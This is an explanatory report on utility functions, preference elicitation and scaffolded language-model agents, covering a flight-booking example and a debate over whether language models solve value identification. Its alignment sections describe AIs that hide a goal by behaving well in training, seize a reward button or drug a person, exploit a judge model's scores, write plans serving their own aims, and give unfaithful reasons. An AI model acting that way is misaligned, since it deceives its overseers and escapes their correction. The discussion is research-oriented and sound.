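# Learning a utility function with a scaffolded language model, and the difficulty of eliciting stable preferences

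## Utility functions, preference elicitation and scaffolded language models

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Economists use utility functions to describe what people choose, decision theorists use them to work out what a person with given preferences ought to choose, and engineers use them to give a program something to maximise. Nobody can observe a person's utility function directly. Preference elicitation means finding out what someone prefers by asking questions or observing choices, and its basic methods go back to the 1920s.

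Large language models, neural networks that produce text in reply to a prompt, offer new ways to elicit preferences and learn utility functions. A model can question a person in ordinary language and turn a loose reply ("nothing too early, unless it saves me a lot") into data for a utility function. It can also answer preference questions itself, either on behalf of a person described to it or without representing anyone in particular. To do any of this over many steps, the model needs a program around it, which researchers call a scaffold.

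Take a program that picks a flight for a traveller who dislikes early departures but is short of money. It finds three.

| Flight | Departure | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn | 6:00 | $90 |
| Mid-morning | 10:00 | $150 |
| Midday | 13:00 | $320 |

The traveller puts the mid-morning flight first, the dawn flight second and the midday flight last, because $320 hurts more than a 6:00 start.

### From a ranking to a scale

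An ordinal utility function records only a ranking, so the numbers 500, 2 and 1 represent the traveller's order as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that such a function exists for a finite set of options exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or ranks them equally. Transitivity means, for example, that if mid-morning is at least as good as dawn, and dawn is at least as good as midday, then mid-morning is at least as good as midday.

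Both conditions have critics. A person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Whether that violates completeness depends on what a preference is. On the "revealed preference" reading, where a preference is whatever a person's choices show, completeness holds automatically because the person must choose something. If a preference is a judgment, completeness can fail because the person may not have formed one. This matters for forced-choice questions, a common format in which the respondent must pick one of two options and cannot decline or declare a tie. These questions produce an answer for every pair, even when the respondent has no judgment about it.

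The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose the traveller preferred dawn to midday, mid-morning to dawn, and midday to mid-morning. Holding a midday ticket, she would swap it for dawn, swap dawn for mid-morning, and then pay a small fee to swap mid-morning for midday. She would have the ticket she started with and less money. Some philosophers reply that different features stand out in different comparisons (price in one pair, departure time in another), so a cycle need not be a mistake.

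A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another gives even odds of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers are only ordinal, 10 can replace 5 without changing the order, and the second gamble then averages 5. An arbitrary choice of label would change which gamble the program recommends.

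A cardinal utility function also carries information about the distances between options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed measuring those distances with lotteries. Set the traveller's worst flight (midday) at 0 and her best (mid-morning) at 1. Then offer her a choice between the dawn flight for certain and a standby ticket that gives her the mid-morning flight with probability *p* and otherwise commits her to the midday flight. At *p* = 0.95 she takes the standby ticket, at *p* = 0.2 she takes the dawn flight, and somewhere in between she does not care which she gets. If that point is *p* = 0.6, then

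u(dawn) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Her indifference between the two options determines a single number. If she had been indifferent at 0.1, she would have considered the dawn flight barely better than the midday one.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If midday is set at 20 and mid-morning at 70 instead, the same indifference puts dawn at 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. Every number on the new scale is 50 times the old one plus 20, much like a conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and both scales lead to the same decisions. Ratios of differences also stay the same. For example, the step from dawn up to mid-morning is two thirds of the step from midday up to dawn on either scale. But "this flight has utility 50" means nothing by itself. Nor can the program add the traveller's utilities to her companion's, because their answers don't establish a common unit. The program can still measure its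 own errors within one person's scale. If it books dawn when mid-morning was available, its regret (the utility of the best available option minus that of the option it recommended) is 0.4 on the first scale.

All of this presumes that the traveller values a lottery at its expected utility, the utility of each prize weighted by its probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what that takes. Besides completeness and transitivity they require two conditions on preferences over lotteries:

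- *Continuity.* If one option is worst, another best and a third in between, some mixture of worst and best is exactly as good as the one in between. No outcome is so bad that every chance of it, however small, rules a gamble out.
- *Independence.* If the traveller prefers dawn to midday, she also prefers a coin-flip between dawn and some third flight to a coin-flip between midday and that same third flight. What two lotteries share should not affect the choice between them.

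Their theorem states that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if the person can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique up to a positive scale factor and a shift of the zero point. The theorem does not require anyone to calculate expected utilities.

People do break these conditions. Against continuity, many say they would accept no chance of death for $10, though the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note. Independence has the more damaging counterexample, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a draw from 100 tickets decides the prize. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400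 when all other tickets pay nothing. The first preference requires

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0),

and the second requires the reverse. No utility function delivers both. For elicitation the consequence is practical: a program that puts lottery questions to such a person will arrive at different numbers depending on which lotteries it happens to use.

Utility can also be measured in money. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) considers offers, each an item at a listed price, and defines an offer's utility as the item's value in dollars minus the price. If the traveller would pay at most $160 for a 6:00 departure, $280 for 10:00 and $300 for 13:00, subtracting the listed prices gives utilities of 70, 130 and −20. This ranks the offers in the same order as before, and most people find these questions easier than lotteries.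 But the method assumes that a dollar always counts the same. The paper lists wealth effects and binding budgets among the cases its model leaves out, and both may well apply to a traveller who is short of money.

### Answers that vary

The traveller may answer the same question differently on two evenings. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this kind of inconsistency as the basis of measurement. In one of his examples, how good a handwriting sample seems to an observer shifts from one occasion to the next. Two samples are far apart on the observer's scale if the observer judges one better nearly every time, and close together if the observer judges it better 55% of the time.

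The modern name for this approach is the random utility model: each option has a fixed score plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the higher total. In Thurstone's version the noise follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Write μ(x) for the score of option x and σ²(x) for the variance of its noise. When the noise on the two options is independent,

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

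where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The other standard version is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a positive "worth" π, and the probability of choosing x over y is x's share of the total:

P(x chosen over y) = π(x) / [π(x) + π(y)] = 1 / (1 + e^−[λ(x) − λ(y)]), with λ = log π.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in the 1920s. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. It is also a random utility model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that noise from a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) leads to the Bradley-Terry model, while Gaussian noise leads to Thurstone's. Developers use the Bradley-Terry formula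 to train chat models on people's comparisons of replies.

Suppose the dawn flight has a Bradley-Terry score λ of 1.2 and the midday flight a score of 0.2. The gap is 1, so the traveller picks dawn with probability 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. Thurstone's formula, with the noise set to the same overall spread, gives about 0.71. The two models usually fit data about equally well, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, likens the choice between them to that between logits and probits, two nearly identical curves used in biological statistics.

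A fitted model can predict the results of comparisons that nobody made. Bradley works through a taste test of four variants of a product, with 372 comparisons. Tasters chose the second variant over the first in 112 of 140 comparisons (80%), and the fitted worths, 0.519 and 0.108, imply 83%. No taster compared the third variant with the fourth, but their fitted worths, 0.229 and 0.143, imply that the third would win about 62% of the time. Elicitation depends on such predictions because a person will tolerate perhaps a dozen questions about flights, and there may be thousands of possible pairs.

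The formulas cannot separate the strength of a preference from noise in the answers. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the Bradley-Terry probability with an explicit noise scale dividing the gap in scores, and points out that multiplying both by the same factor changes nothing observable. A traveller who picks dawn 73% of the time may have a strong preference but answer carelessly, or have a weak one and answer more carefully. For the same reason, a score of 1.2 here is not on the same scale as the 0.6 from the lottery question. The lottery used two chosen flights to set its unit, whereas the random utility model uses the amount of noise in the answers.

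Fitting a single utility function also assumes that one set of scores underlies all the choices and that every inconsistency is noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reject this assumption for language models and propose that a model's choices can mix several orderings, each internally consistent.

### The scaffold as a loop

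A language model takes in text and produces text, and nothing carries over from one call to the next unless a program supplies it again. A scaffold is a program that does this. It calls the model repeatedly and adds memory, retrieval, calculation or planning without changing the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for the fixed part of an agent outside the weights. In the paper, this part includes the instructions at the start of every call, the code that passes the model's requests to tools, and the code that extracts a usable answer from the model's text.

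In the flight program, one turn of the loop might begin with a *prompt* containing the three flights and an instruction to write one question for the traveller. The model's *answer* is a question asking whether she would leave at 6:00 to save $60. She replies that she would, but not on a Monday. The scaffold has the model summarize her reply and puts the summary in *storage*. Before the next step, *retrieval* fetches the notes relevant to these flights, including one from March about a missed 7:00 train. Ordinary code then does the *calculation*, updating the posterior (the probabilities assigned to candidate utility functions given the evidence so far) and computing each flight's expected utility. The scaffold puts the result in the *next prompt*, which instructs the model either to make a recommendation or to ask another question, ideally the one with the highest expected information gain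 (the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty).

Real scaffolds divide this work in different ways. *DCAS* (2026), a study of command-line agents, finds that all four scaffolds it examines follow a similar cycle. The model proposes its next move or a piece of a plan, the scaffold reports what happened, and the two alternate until the task is done. The scaffolds differ mostly in how they plan. The model can also handle part of the storage. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), standing instructions direct the model to check a folder of notes before responding, save the gist of any feedback under a reusable file name, and update an old note instead of adding a duplicate.

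The code outside the model can account for much of a system's performance. In May 2026, Hebbar and colleagues had one model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) rewrite the scaffold around another (gpt-oss-120b) for a task of sorting Chinese criminal cases into 191 charges. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50.0% without any change to gpt-oss-120b's weights, and the revised scaffold relied on a conventional text classifier. Training the weights as well raised accuracy to 70.1%. Similarly, a flight program may recommend well because of its fitting code, its notes or its model, and the only way to find out which is to compare its performance with each part removed.

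### Interviewer, stand-in, respondent

Language models enter this work in three roles, and the literature uses the word "preferences" in all of them.

As an *interviewer*, the model elicits a person's preferences by writing questions and turning the replies into data. Ford and colleagues cite two systems of this kind. PEBOL converts a user's free-text replies into evidence about the utility of each item. In a rental-listing system by Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, an automated interview supplies a first estimate of how much each feature matters to the person, whose comparisons then revise it.

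As a *stand-in*, the model answers preference questions on behalf of a described person. The scaffold supplies a sentence or two about the traveller and prompts the model to say how much she would pay for the 10:00 flight. She may never see the question herself. This is inexpensive and allows hundreds of questions, whereas a person would tolerate only ten.

When the model is a *respondent*, its own preferences are being measured. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and required the single letter A or B as a reply. The prompt did not describe a person. These are stated preferences, given in answer to a question, rather than preferences inferred from a model's actions. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and pooled the results to allow for framing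 effects, which are changes in the answer caused by wording or format when the options are meant to be the same.

Evidence about a language model in one role does not automatically apply to another. A model may write excellent questions about flights and still guess the traveller's answers badly, because writing good questions does not require knowing the answers. A stand-in's answers may be self-consistent, meaning that one utility function can reproduce all of its average answers, and still fail to describe the person it stands in for. Ford and colleagues make this point about their own audit, which used no human data. Similarly, a model's coherent choices between outcomes as unrelated as parrots and property rights are no evidence of what a traveller would pay to sleep until eight. Mazeika and colleagues also discuss reward models, the scoring programs that developers fit to human ratings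 in order to train chat models. They warn that a reward model represents a kind of utility but should not be mistaken for the values of the language model it helps to train.

One system can also combine the roles. Suppose the flight program asks the traveller five questions and has the model answer fifty more on her behalf. If she likes the recommendation, the reason may be her five answers or the model's fifty guesses. Checking the guesses requires asking her some of those fifty questions.

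## The case for building an explicit value function from a language model

The flight program needs a utility function for only a few tickets. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have long discussed a much broader utility function, usually called a human value function, that would rate any outcome by human standards.

Some AI safety researchers wanted an explicit value function because they pictured an advanced AI system as a stored objective plus a search procedure that looks for the actions scoring highest on it. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* to illustrate the danger of an objective that leaves things out. Mickey Mouse's objective for the broom includes only a full cauldron and nothing else he cares about, so the broom floods the room. Soares's colleague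 Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier told a story about a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building. The wish mentions only her distance from the middle of the building, so throwing her out satisfies it. A safe wish would have to cover her survival, her health and a great deal more.

A system might understand all of this and still be no help, since it could lie about what people value or say nothing. People could use an explicit function to evaluate any outcome, compare the result with their own judgment, and give the function to another program as its objective. People at MIRI used the term "value identification" for the task of producing such a function. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

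### Barnett's argument

In 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett argued that language models had made this job much easier. The argument runs as follows.

1. Solving value identification means having a function that people can query about any outcome, and whose answers are about as reliable as an ordinary person's.
2. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger expected this to be hard, largely because human values are too complex to write down.
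3. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally does what a user meant instead of what the user literally typed.
4. It gives those answers openly, in text, so people can use what it has learned about values.
5. Later models that also take in images and other data could therefore rate outcomes as good or bad, and their ratings would serve as an adequate value function.

Barnett concluded that the three should now consider this part of alignment easier than they once did. In 2024 he argued that getting an AI to pursue human values looks hard partly because the values are so complicated. If a function already encodes them, the AI only has to pursue that function, and a reference to a function is short. One commenter summarized this as a line of code that queries GPT about what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary.

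A critic pointed out that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Another commenter found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas an embedded language model could read the system's entire chain of reasoning. Those advantages in speed and context are real, but they do not make the model's verdicts better than a well-informed person's.

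Barnett based the third step on general experience with GPT-4, not on a measurement. Much better models have appeared since, but they do not settle the dispute, because Soares never contested that GPT-4 could nearly match ordinary people at this. The argument also depends on the answers staying reliable for the outcomes a capable planner would consider, which may be nothing like the ones people ask a chatbot about.

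### Prediction, preference and the proxy problem

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He argued that the complexity of human values makes it harder to get them into an AI's preferences, and that getting them into its predictions does not achieve this. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need them but fails for other reasons.

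The pessimists argued that preferences are harder to instil than beliefs because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. A system with a mistaken picture of chemistry makes wrong predictions, and the defect that caused them will probably cause errors in other subjects too, but a system indifferent to human welfare can predict just as well as a benevolent one. A commenter objected that developers choose the training signal and can penalize bad conduct as readily as bad predictions. The pessimists replied with the example of an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi but believes that good behavior will serve this goal. It behaves well throughout training, so training never selects against that goal.

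Another commenter made the worry more exact. Write K(g | W) for the number of bits it takes to specify a goal g to a system that already has a model W of the world. Suppose two goals fit the training data equally well, and training favors the simpler one, with each extra bit halving a goal's probability. The odds of getting human values V over a rival goal R are then

P(V) / P(R) = 2^[K(R | W) − K(V | W)].

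As an invented example, if it takes 60 bits to specify human values (V) and 40 to specify a rival (R), the odds are about a million to one against V. A better world model might reduce these to 30 and 10 bits. Human values would then be far easier to specify, but the odds would be the same because the gap is still 20 bits. To improve the odds, language models must save more bits on human values than on the rivals.

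Barnett's function might do this, since "maximize what this function returns" is a short instruction. But the competing instruction to produce high scores is also short. Yudkowsky noted in 2024 that something physical has to compute any function attached to an AI. If a person does this by pressing a button, the AI may discover that drugging the person or seizing the button also produces high scores.

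Soares also objected to the quality of the function itself. He recalled telling people at an AI company around the end of 2021 that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions, so GPT-4's answers did not surprise him. He expected trouble once a powerful planner pushed hard toward GPT-4's idea of what is moral, even if its builders could aim it perfectly. The answers people approve of match what they value in everyday dilemmas, but the two can differ in cases that look good to a judge and are not, and maximization tends to find such cases. One commenter imagined an agent that reads a paper containing a string of text that the judging model happens to score very highly. If the agent's goal is a high score, it will output that text whenever it can, however harmful the text is.

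Barnett answered that his claim was only about specification. He had already written that GPT-4 might not care about human values at all, and that MIRI had never expected AI to fail to understand them. In later terms, his claim was about outer alignment (stating the right objective) rather than inner alignment (getting a system to adopt it). Yudkowsky rejected that division as a later invention that did not fit his essay. Bensinger said that MIRI had never regarded a queryable value function as an important part of the problem. Barnett then cited a page, presumably by Yudkowsky, which said that a function returning humanity's true values "probably solves the whole problem" for a superintelligence. The page supports Barnett's view that such a function is important, but the function it describes would require much more than an ordinary person's judgment.

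Unlike the replies about caring, Soares's complaint undermines Barnett's narrow claim, because a specification is faulty if it gives wrong verdicts on the cases a planner will seek out. Barnett conceded that a human-level specification might have strange bugs when a system optimized it to the extreme. He was more hopeful that people could catch them, since checking a plan is usually easier than producing one and limited AI tools can help with the checking. Assuming researchers also solved inner alignment, he gave better than even odds to strategies like asking a model whether outcomes are good and using its answers as the reward for training a more independent system.

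How much the faults matter depends on what the planner can do. A program choosing among three flights has few ways to exploit a mistaken utility. Another commenter observed that the same mismatch between an AI's values and a person's could be harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in a robot, because the robot has many more ways to act on it.

### Reported values and idealized values

One reader of the whole exchange suspected that Barnett and most commenters used "human values" to mean what people report when asked about their values or about what they would do in some situation, while the MIRI side meant what people would value after an ideal process of reflection. Yudkowsky calls the result of that process coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and worked through their disagreements.

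If asked today, the traveller would take the dawn flight over the midday one and save $230. After a year of early starts, she might say that she had always undervalued sleep and wished she had chosen differently. A questionnaire can capture her first preference but not the second, because she has not yet done the reflection that would produce it.

According to the reader, anyone can get reported values by asking GPT-4 or a stranger, but idealized values would require new moral concepts and arguments, which might be as hard to find as original discoveries in science. Soares made the related point that few people have a ready-made concept of what the far future should contain, and that what they would want from it depends on how they reflect and resolve their inner conflicts. In the short term, he would aim an AI at one limited but decisive task rather than try to give it human values. For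 the long term, he suggested an indirect approach, in which people specify the process of reflection and the AI works out where it leads. But he warned against using a language model's imitation of that process, since small errors in how it reflects could compound into large differences in what it ends up valuing.

Barnett agreed that an AI with unrestricted control over the future would need something like idealized values. An AI that carries out limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing patients, needs only a description of acceptable results and side effects. He took GPT-4's grasp of what users mean as substantial progress on that. The MIRI material he cited partly supports him, since it treats safe tasks as a simpler target than all of human values, although it calls even that target "insanely difficult".

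The reader who distinguished idealized values from reported values doubted that idealized values are a coherent notion. Idealized values cannot serve as a benchmark in an experiment, because nobody has a list of them to compare with a model's answers. The elicitation methods in the rest of this report aim at reported values, and even those are consistent with more than one utility function.

### Utilities with error bars

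Roger Dearnaley, another writer on alignment, accepts that language models already do well at questions such as which of two outcomes is better and by how much, but he doubts that anyone could turn this ability into a single simple formula. Much of what libraries hold, from medicine to economics to literature, concerns what makes people better or worse off. Dearnaley guesses that a utility function condensing all of it would still take up petabytes. People could query such a function, but even though it would be explicit, they could not inspect it by reading through it, just as they cannot with a neural network.

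He also expects any such function to fail in unfamiliar situations. All the evidence about human welfare comes from situations that people have already lived through or studied, so it is of little use for predicting how future technologies would affect people's needs. He proposes reporting how uncertain each utility is and choosing cautiously. Language models make rough, intuitive estimates and have probably picked up human biases, so he would prompt them to calculate explicitly when a decision needs accuracy. He would also have them research utility models, each labelled with its error bars and the range of situations in which it applies.

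A simple version of this scores each option x as

score(x) = m(x) − k · s(x),

where m is the estimated utility, s its standard deviation and k the degree of caution. Suppose the traveller's mid-morning flight sells out. The program knows her well enough to put the dawn flight at 0.6, give or take 0.05. It also finds an overnight coach, a kind of trip she has never discussed, and guesses 0.8, give or take 0.3. With k = 1 the dawn flight wins by 0.55 to 0.50. With k = 0.5 the coach wins by 0.65 to 0.575.

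The traveller's preferences about flights don't determine k, so the designer has to choose it. The more serious objection is that the standard deviation s is itself a guess if, as Dearnaley says, the uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that nobody knows the probabilities involved. The value of s may also come from the same model that produced the estimate. If the model puts the coach at 0.8, give or take 0.02, because it has misunderstood what kind of coach it is, the penalty almost disappears and the program books the coach. The proposal works only if s is larger where the model's errors are larger. Dearnaley suggests building the function so that its values fall in every direction away from well-understood cases, but this too requires a reliable way to tell when a case is no longer well understood.

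A commenter on Dearnaley's essay, who had his own scheme for aligning such agents, thought human preferences belonged mainly in the planning instructions. He would prompt the agent, in a single sentence, for a plan that achieves some goal and that most people would judge to make the world better.

### Goals written in plain language

*Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, gives the fullest defense of that idea. It defines a language agent as a language model inside a scaffold that stores the agent's beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences. Its main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo. Each resident starts with a written backstory that includes goals. The scaffold adds a resident's observations to a memory file and has the model rate their importance,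 draw general conclusions from them, and then write a plan for the day. In one run, a resident whose goal was to stand in a local election spent the day asking the others for votes.

Nobody gives these agents a numerical utility function. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that plain sentences serve the same purpose with fewer accidents, and they discuss three familiar problems.

- *A badly chosen reward.* In the video game CoastRunners, developers rewarded a boat-racing program for hitting targets along the course, and it learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same few targets again and again. A language agent could simply be told to win the race.
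- *The wrong lesson from training.* One program learned to open chests with keys in a world where keys were scarce. In a world with plenty of keys it went on collecting them for their own sake. A language agent can use the fact that keys are only a means of opening chests.
- *Unreadable decisions.* Nobody can read an ordinary neural network's goals off its weights. A language agent's goals and plans are in a file.

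In the journal version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that none of this requires the agents to have real beliefs or desires, only to behave as if they did.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then estimate the effect on the risk of catastrophe. They use the last four of the six propositions into which Carlsmith divided that risk in 2021. The probability of each is conditional on human-level AI arriving and on the earlier propositions among the four being true. They lower the first three probabilities in two ways.

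| Step | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

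The total falls by a factor of about 200 in one version and about five in the other. The difference comes entirely from how the two philosophers translate phrases such as "very substantially" into numbers, so the table shows how much is at stake in the argument but adds no evidence for it. Kirk-Giannini, replying to a critic, Yum, stresses that the estimate covers catastrophes in which people lose control of an AI, not those that people cause by misusing one. Goldstein has also argued against optimism about alignment. One difficulty that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list is that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

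The obvious weak point is the language model at the center, which might have aims of its own and write a party plan that quietly serves them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that nobody tells the model that its text is driving an agent, and that its weights do not change while the agent runs. Any long-term scheme would therefore have to go into the memory file, where people could read it. A second model could also check each plan before the agent acts. The assurance that the model isn't told about the agent suits Smallville better than it suits current coding agents, whose scaffolds report the result of each move back to the model. A commenter asked Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini why they said so little about attacks on the core model, when an earlier, similar proposal included burdensome precautions against them.

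Developers use rewards to train the core model too, so a badly chosen reward can affect how it interprets even a plainly worded goal. The philosophers' own examples include models trained on human approval that tell users what they seem to want to hear.

The reasons a model writes also don't always match the real ones. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a hint in the prompt could sway GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, and that the models could then justify their answers without mentioning it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond that agents would not receive biased prompts, and that GPT-4 did not make the mistake when they tried similar prompts. The first response overlooks cases like the flight program, whose prompts contain the traveller's own remarks. A remark such as "I suppose the dawn flight is best" is the sort of hint that Turpin and colleagues used.

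*Scaffolded LLMs*, a post written partly in response, accepts that storing information in plain language is an obvious gain for safety but argues that the words may not mean to the model what they mean to a reader. Its clearest evidence is the "glitch tokens" that Watkins and Rumbelow found in 2023, strings of text that made some GPT-3 models respond bizarrely. Poisoned training data could also give innocent-looking phrases unexpected effects, though the post acknowledges that the research on this dealt with single models, not scaffolds, and that later training may reduce the problem. These cases show that misreadings can happen, but not how often they do.

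Ambiguity is a more ordinary problem, and it can arise even when the model has no defect. *Scaffolded LLMs* retells Dan Neidle's account of asking AutoGPT, an early language agent, to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes. It found some, then tried to report them to the UK tax authority. The request did not forbid that, and many people would have considered it a sensible next step. To avoid such surprises, users would have to spell out more and more conditions, and they would again face the burden of complete specification, in English instead of code.

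The last concern in the post is that a goal stored in one clearly marked place is easy for people to monitor but equally easy for the agent to rewrite. If the flight program's notes include the line "price matters most", the traveller can spot it and correct it. But the model also writes to those notes when the scaffold has it summarize her replies. One inaccurate summary can change the program's goal from then on, unless she reads the notes and corrects the error or the scaffold keeps the goal where the model cannot edit it.

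## Interviewing a person and updating a belief about their utility

An interviewing program repeats the scaffold's loop of question, reply and update until it is ready to recommend something. Designers differ most over where to keep the program's belief about the person's utility function. The simplest systems keep only the transcript, which the language model must reinterpret at every call. In more elaborate systems, ordinary code keeps an explicit posterior and updates it after every answer.

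When the traveller says "nothing too early, unless it saves me a lot", a transcript just records the sentence. To update an explicit belief, the program has to turn the sentence into numbers, by lowering the probability of utility functions that ignore departure times and of those in which no saving makes up for an early start.

### Free-form interviews

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) tests the transcript approach, which it calls GATE (generative active task elicitation). The researchers give GPT-4 the transcript so far and ask it to write the question whose answer would reveal the most. After the interview, they give it the transcript and a new case, and it returns the probability that the person would say yes. They tried open-ended questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented examples for the person to judge. In early trials, people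 conversed freely with the model, but it sometimes repeated itself or focused on the latest reply and lost track of the task, so the researchers limited each interview to one kind of question.

They registered the experiments in advance and recruited 388 people. Each participant spent five minutes on one method and then judged every test case in one of three tasks:

- *Articles.* Which of 16 newspaper and magazine articles would you like to read?
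- *Morality.* In which of 28 situations is it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread?
- *Email addresses.* Which of 54 strings look like well-formed addresses? (This measures what people believe more than what they want.)

Instead of being interviewed, some participants spent up to five minutes writing a paragraph about their preferences. In the article task, two more groups labelled real articles, which the program picked either at random or from clusters chosen for variety. Li and colleagues measured the probability that GPT-4 gave to each participant's actual answer. They added up its improvement over the starting level across the five minutes, so a method that improved predictions early scored higher than one that reached the same level only at the end.

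On articles and email addresses, the interviews beat the alternatives by a statistically significant margin. On morality, open-ended questions did about as well as written paragraphs. The email result is weaker than it looks, because the paragraphs there left GPT-4 predicting slightly worse than it did with no information. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and later accepted user@domain.edu. When Li and colleagues looked only at accuracy after the full five minutes, the interviews' lead was often no longer significant, so their advantage was mostly speed.

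People also overestimated how much their paragraphs covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, the writers in the article task rated their coverage at 5.3 before seeing the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. An interview can bring up a case that the person would not have thought of. The interviews don't seem to have changed anyone's mind, since people who were interviewed judged the test cases much as the writers did.

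The interviews used the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Mixtral, an open model, did about as well on articles, although it tended to fixate on one topic. After one participant mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral asked more than ten questions about the genre. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, its next question was about running as preparation for emergencies. The researchers also had GPT-4o make predictions from the old transcripts. The results held on articles but were weaker on email addresses, and the researchers attributed this to GPT-4o's sensitivity to noisy answers. In their example, a participant said that an address need not have a period after the @ sign, then accepted one that did, whereas GPT-4o had predicted a rejection. Those two answers are compatible, so the error may come from GPT-4o's reading of the transcript rather than from noise in the participant's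 answers.

### What a question is worth

A model that keeps returning to one subject has no measure of what it still needs to find out. Expected information gain supplies one. Write θ for the unknown utility function and H for entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possibilities. Two equally likely candidates amount to one bit of uncertainty, and certainty amounts to zero. For a question q with possible answers y,

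EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) H(θ | y, q),

which is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer.

Suppose the flight program has narrowed the traveller down to two equally likely utility functions. In one she cares mostly about money, and in the other mostly about sleep. The program could ask whether she would leave at 6:00 to save $60. The money-minded traveller would say yes with probability 0.9 and the sleep-minded one with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a yes raises the probability of the money-minded function from 0.5 to

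(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

and a no lowers it to 0.1. Either answer leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the question gains about 0.53 bits. The program could instead ask whether she likes to book well ahead, to which the two travellers would say yes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. A yes moves the belief only to 0.55 and a no to 0.44. The expected gain is about 0.007 bits, roughly a seventieth as much.

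The same quantity has another form:

EIG(q) = H(y | q) − average over θ of H(y | θ, q).

This is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would remain if the program knew the utility function. The answers to both flight questions are close to a coin toss in advance, but knowing the traveller's utility function would nearly settle her answer about the 6:00 flight and would barely help predict her answer about booking. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example, in which someone's favourite ice cream is hard to guess but knowing it doesn't help a program recommend films. Several earlier systems chose the question with the most unpredictable answer, so they would rate the ice cream question highly.

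BED-LLM applies the full formula to a belief written as text. At each turn, the model writes a varied batch of hypotheses, such as descriptions of a person's taste in films. The scaffold discards any hypothesis under which one of the person's earlier answers had a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes several questions and gives the probability of each possible answer under each hypothesis. Code uses these probabilities to compute each question's expected gain and pick which one to ask.

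The discarding step is necessary because models sometimes propose hypotheses that contradict the transcript. In a game of 20 Questions, GPT-4o-mini listed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks as candidates even though the transcript stated that the mystery person was male. In games about animals, GPT-4o identified the animal 93% of the time with the whole method and 45% of the time when it wrote its own questions. When the scaffold computed information gains from unfiltered hypotheses, the success rate was only 25%, worse than with no calculation.

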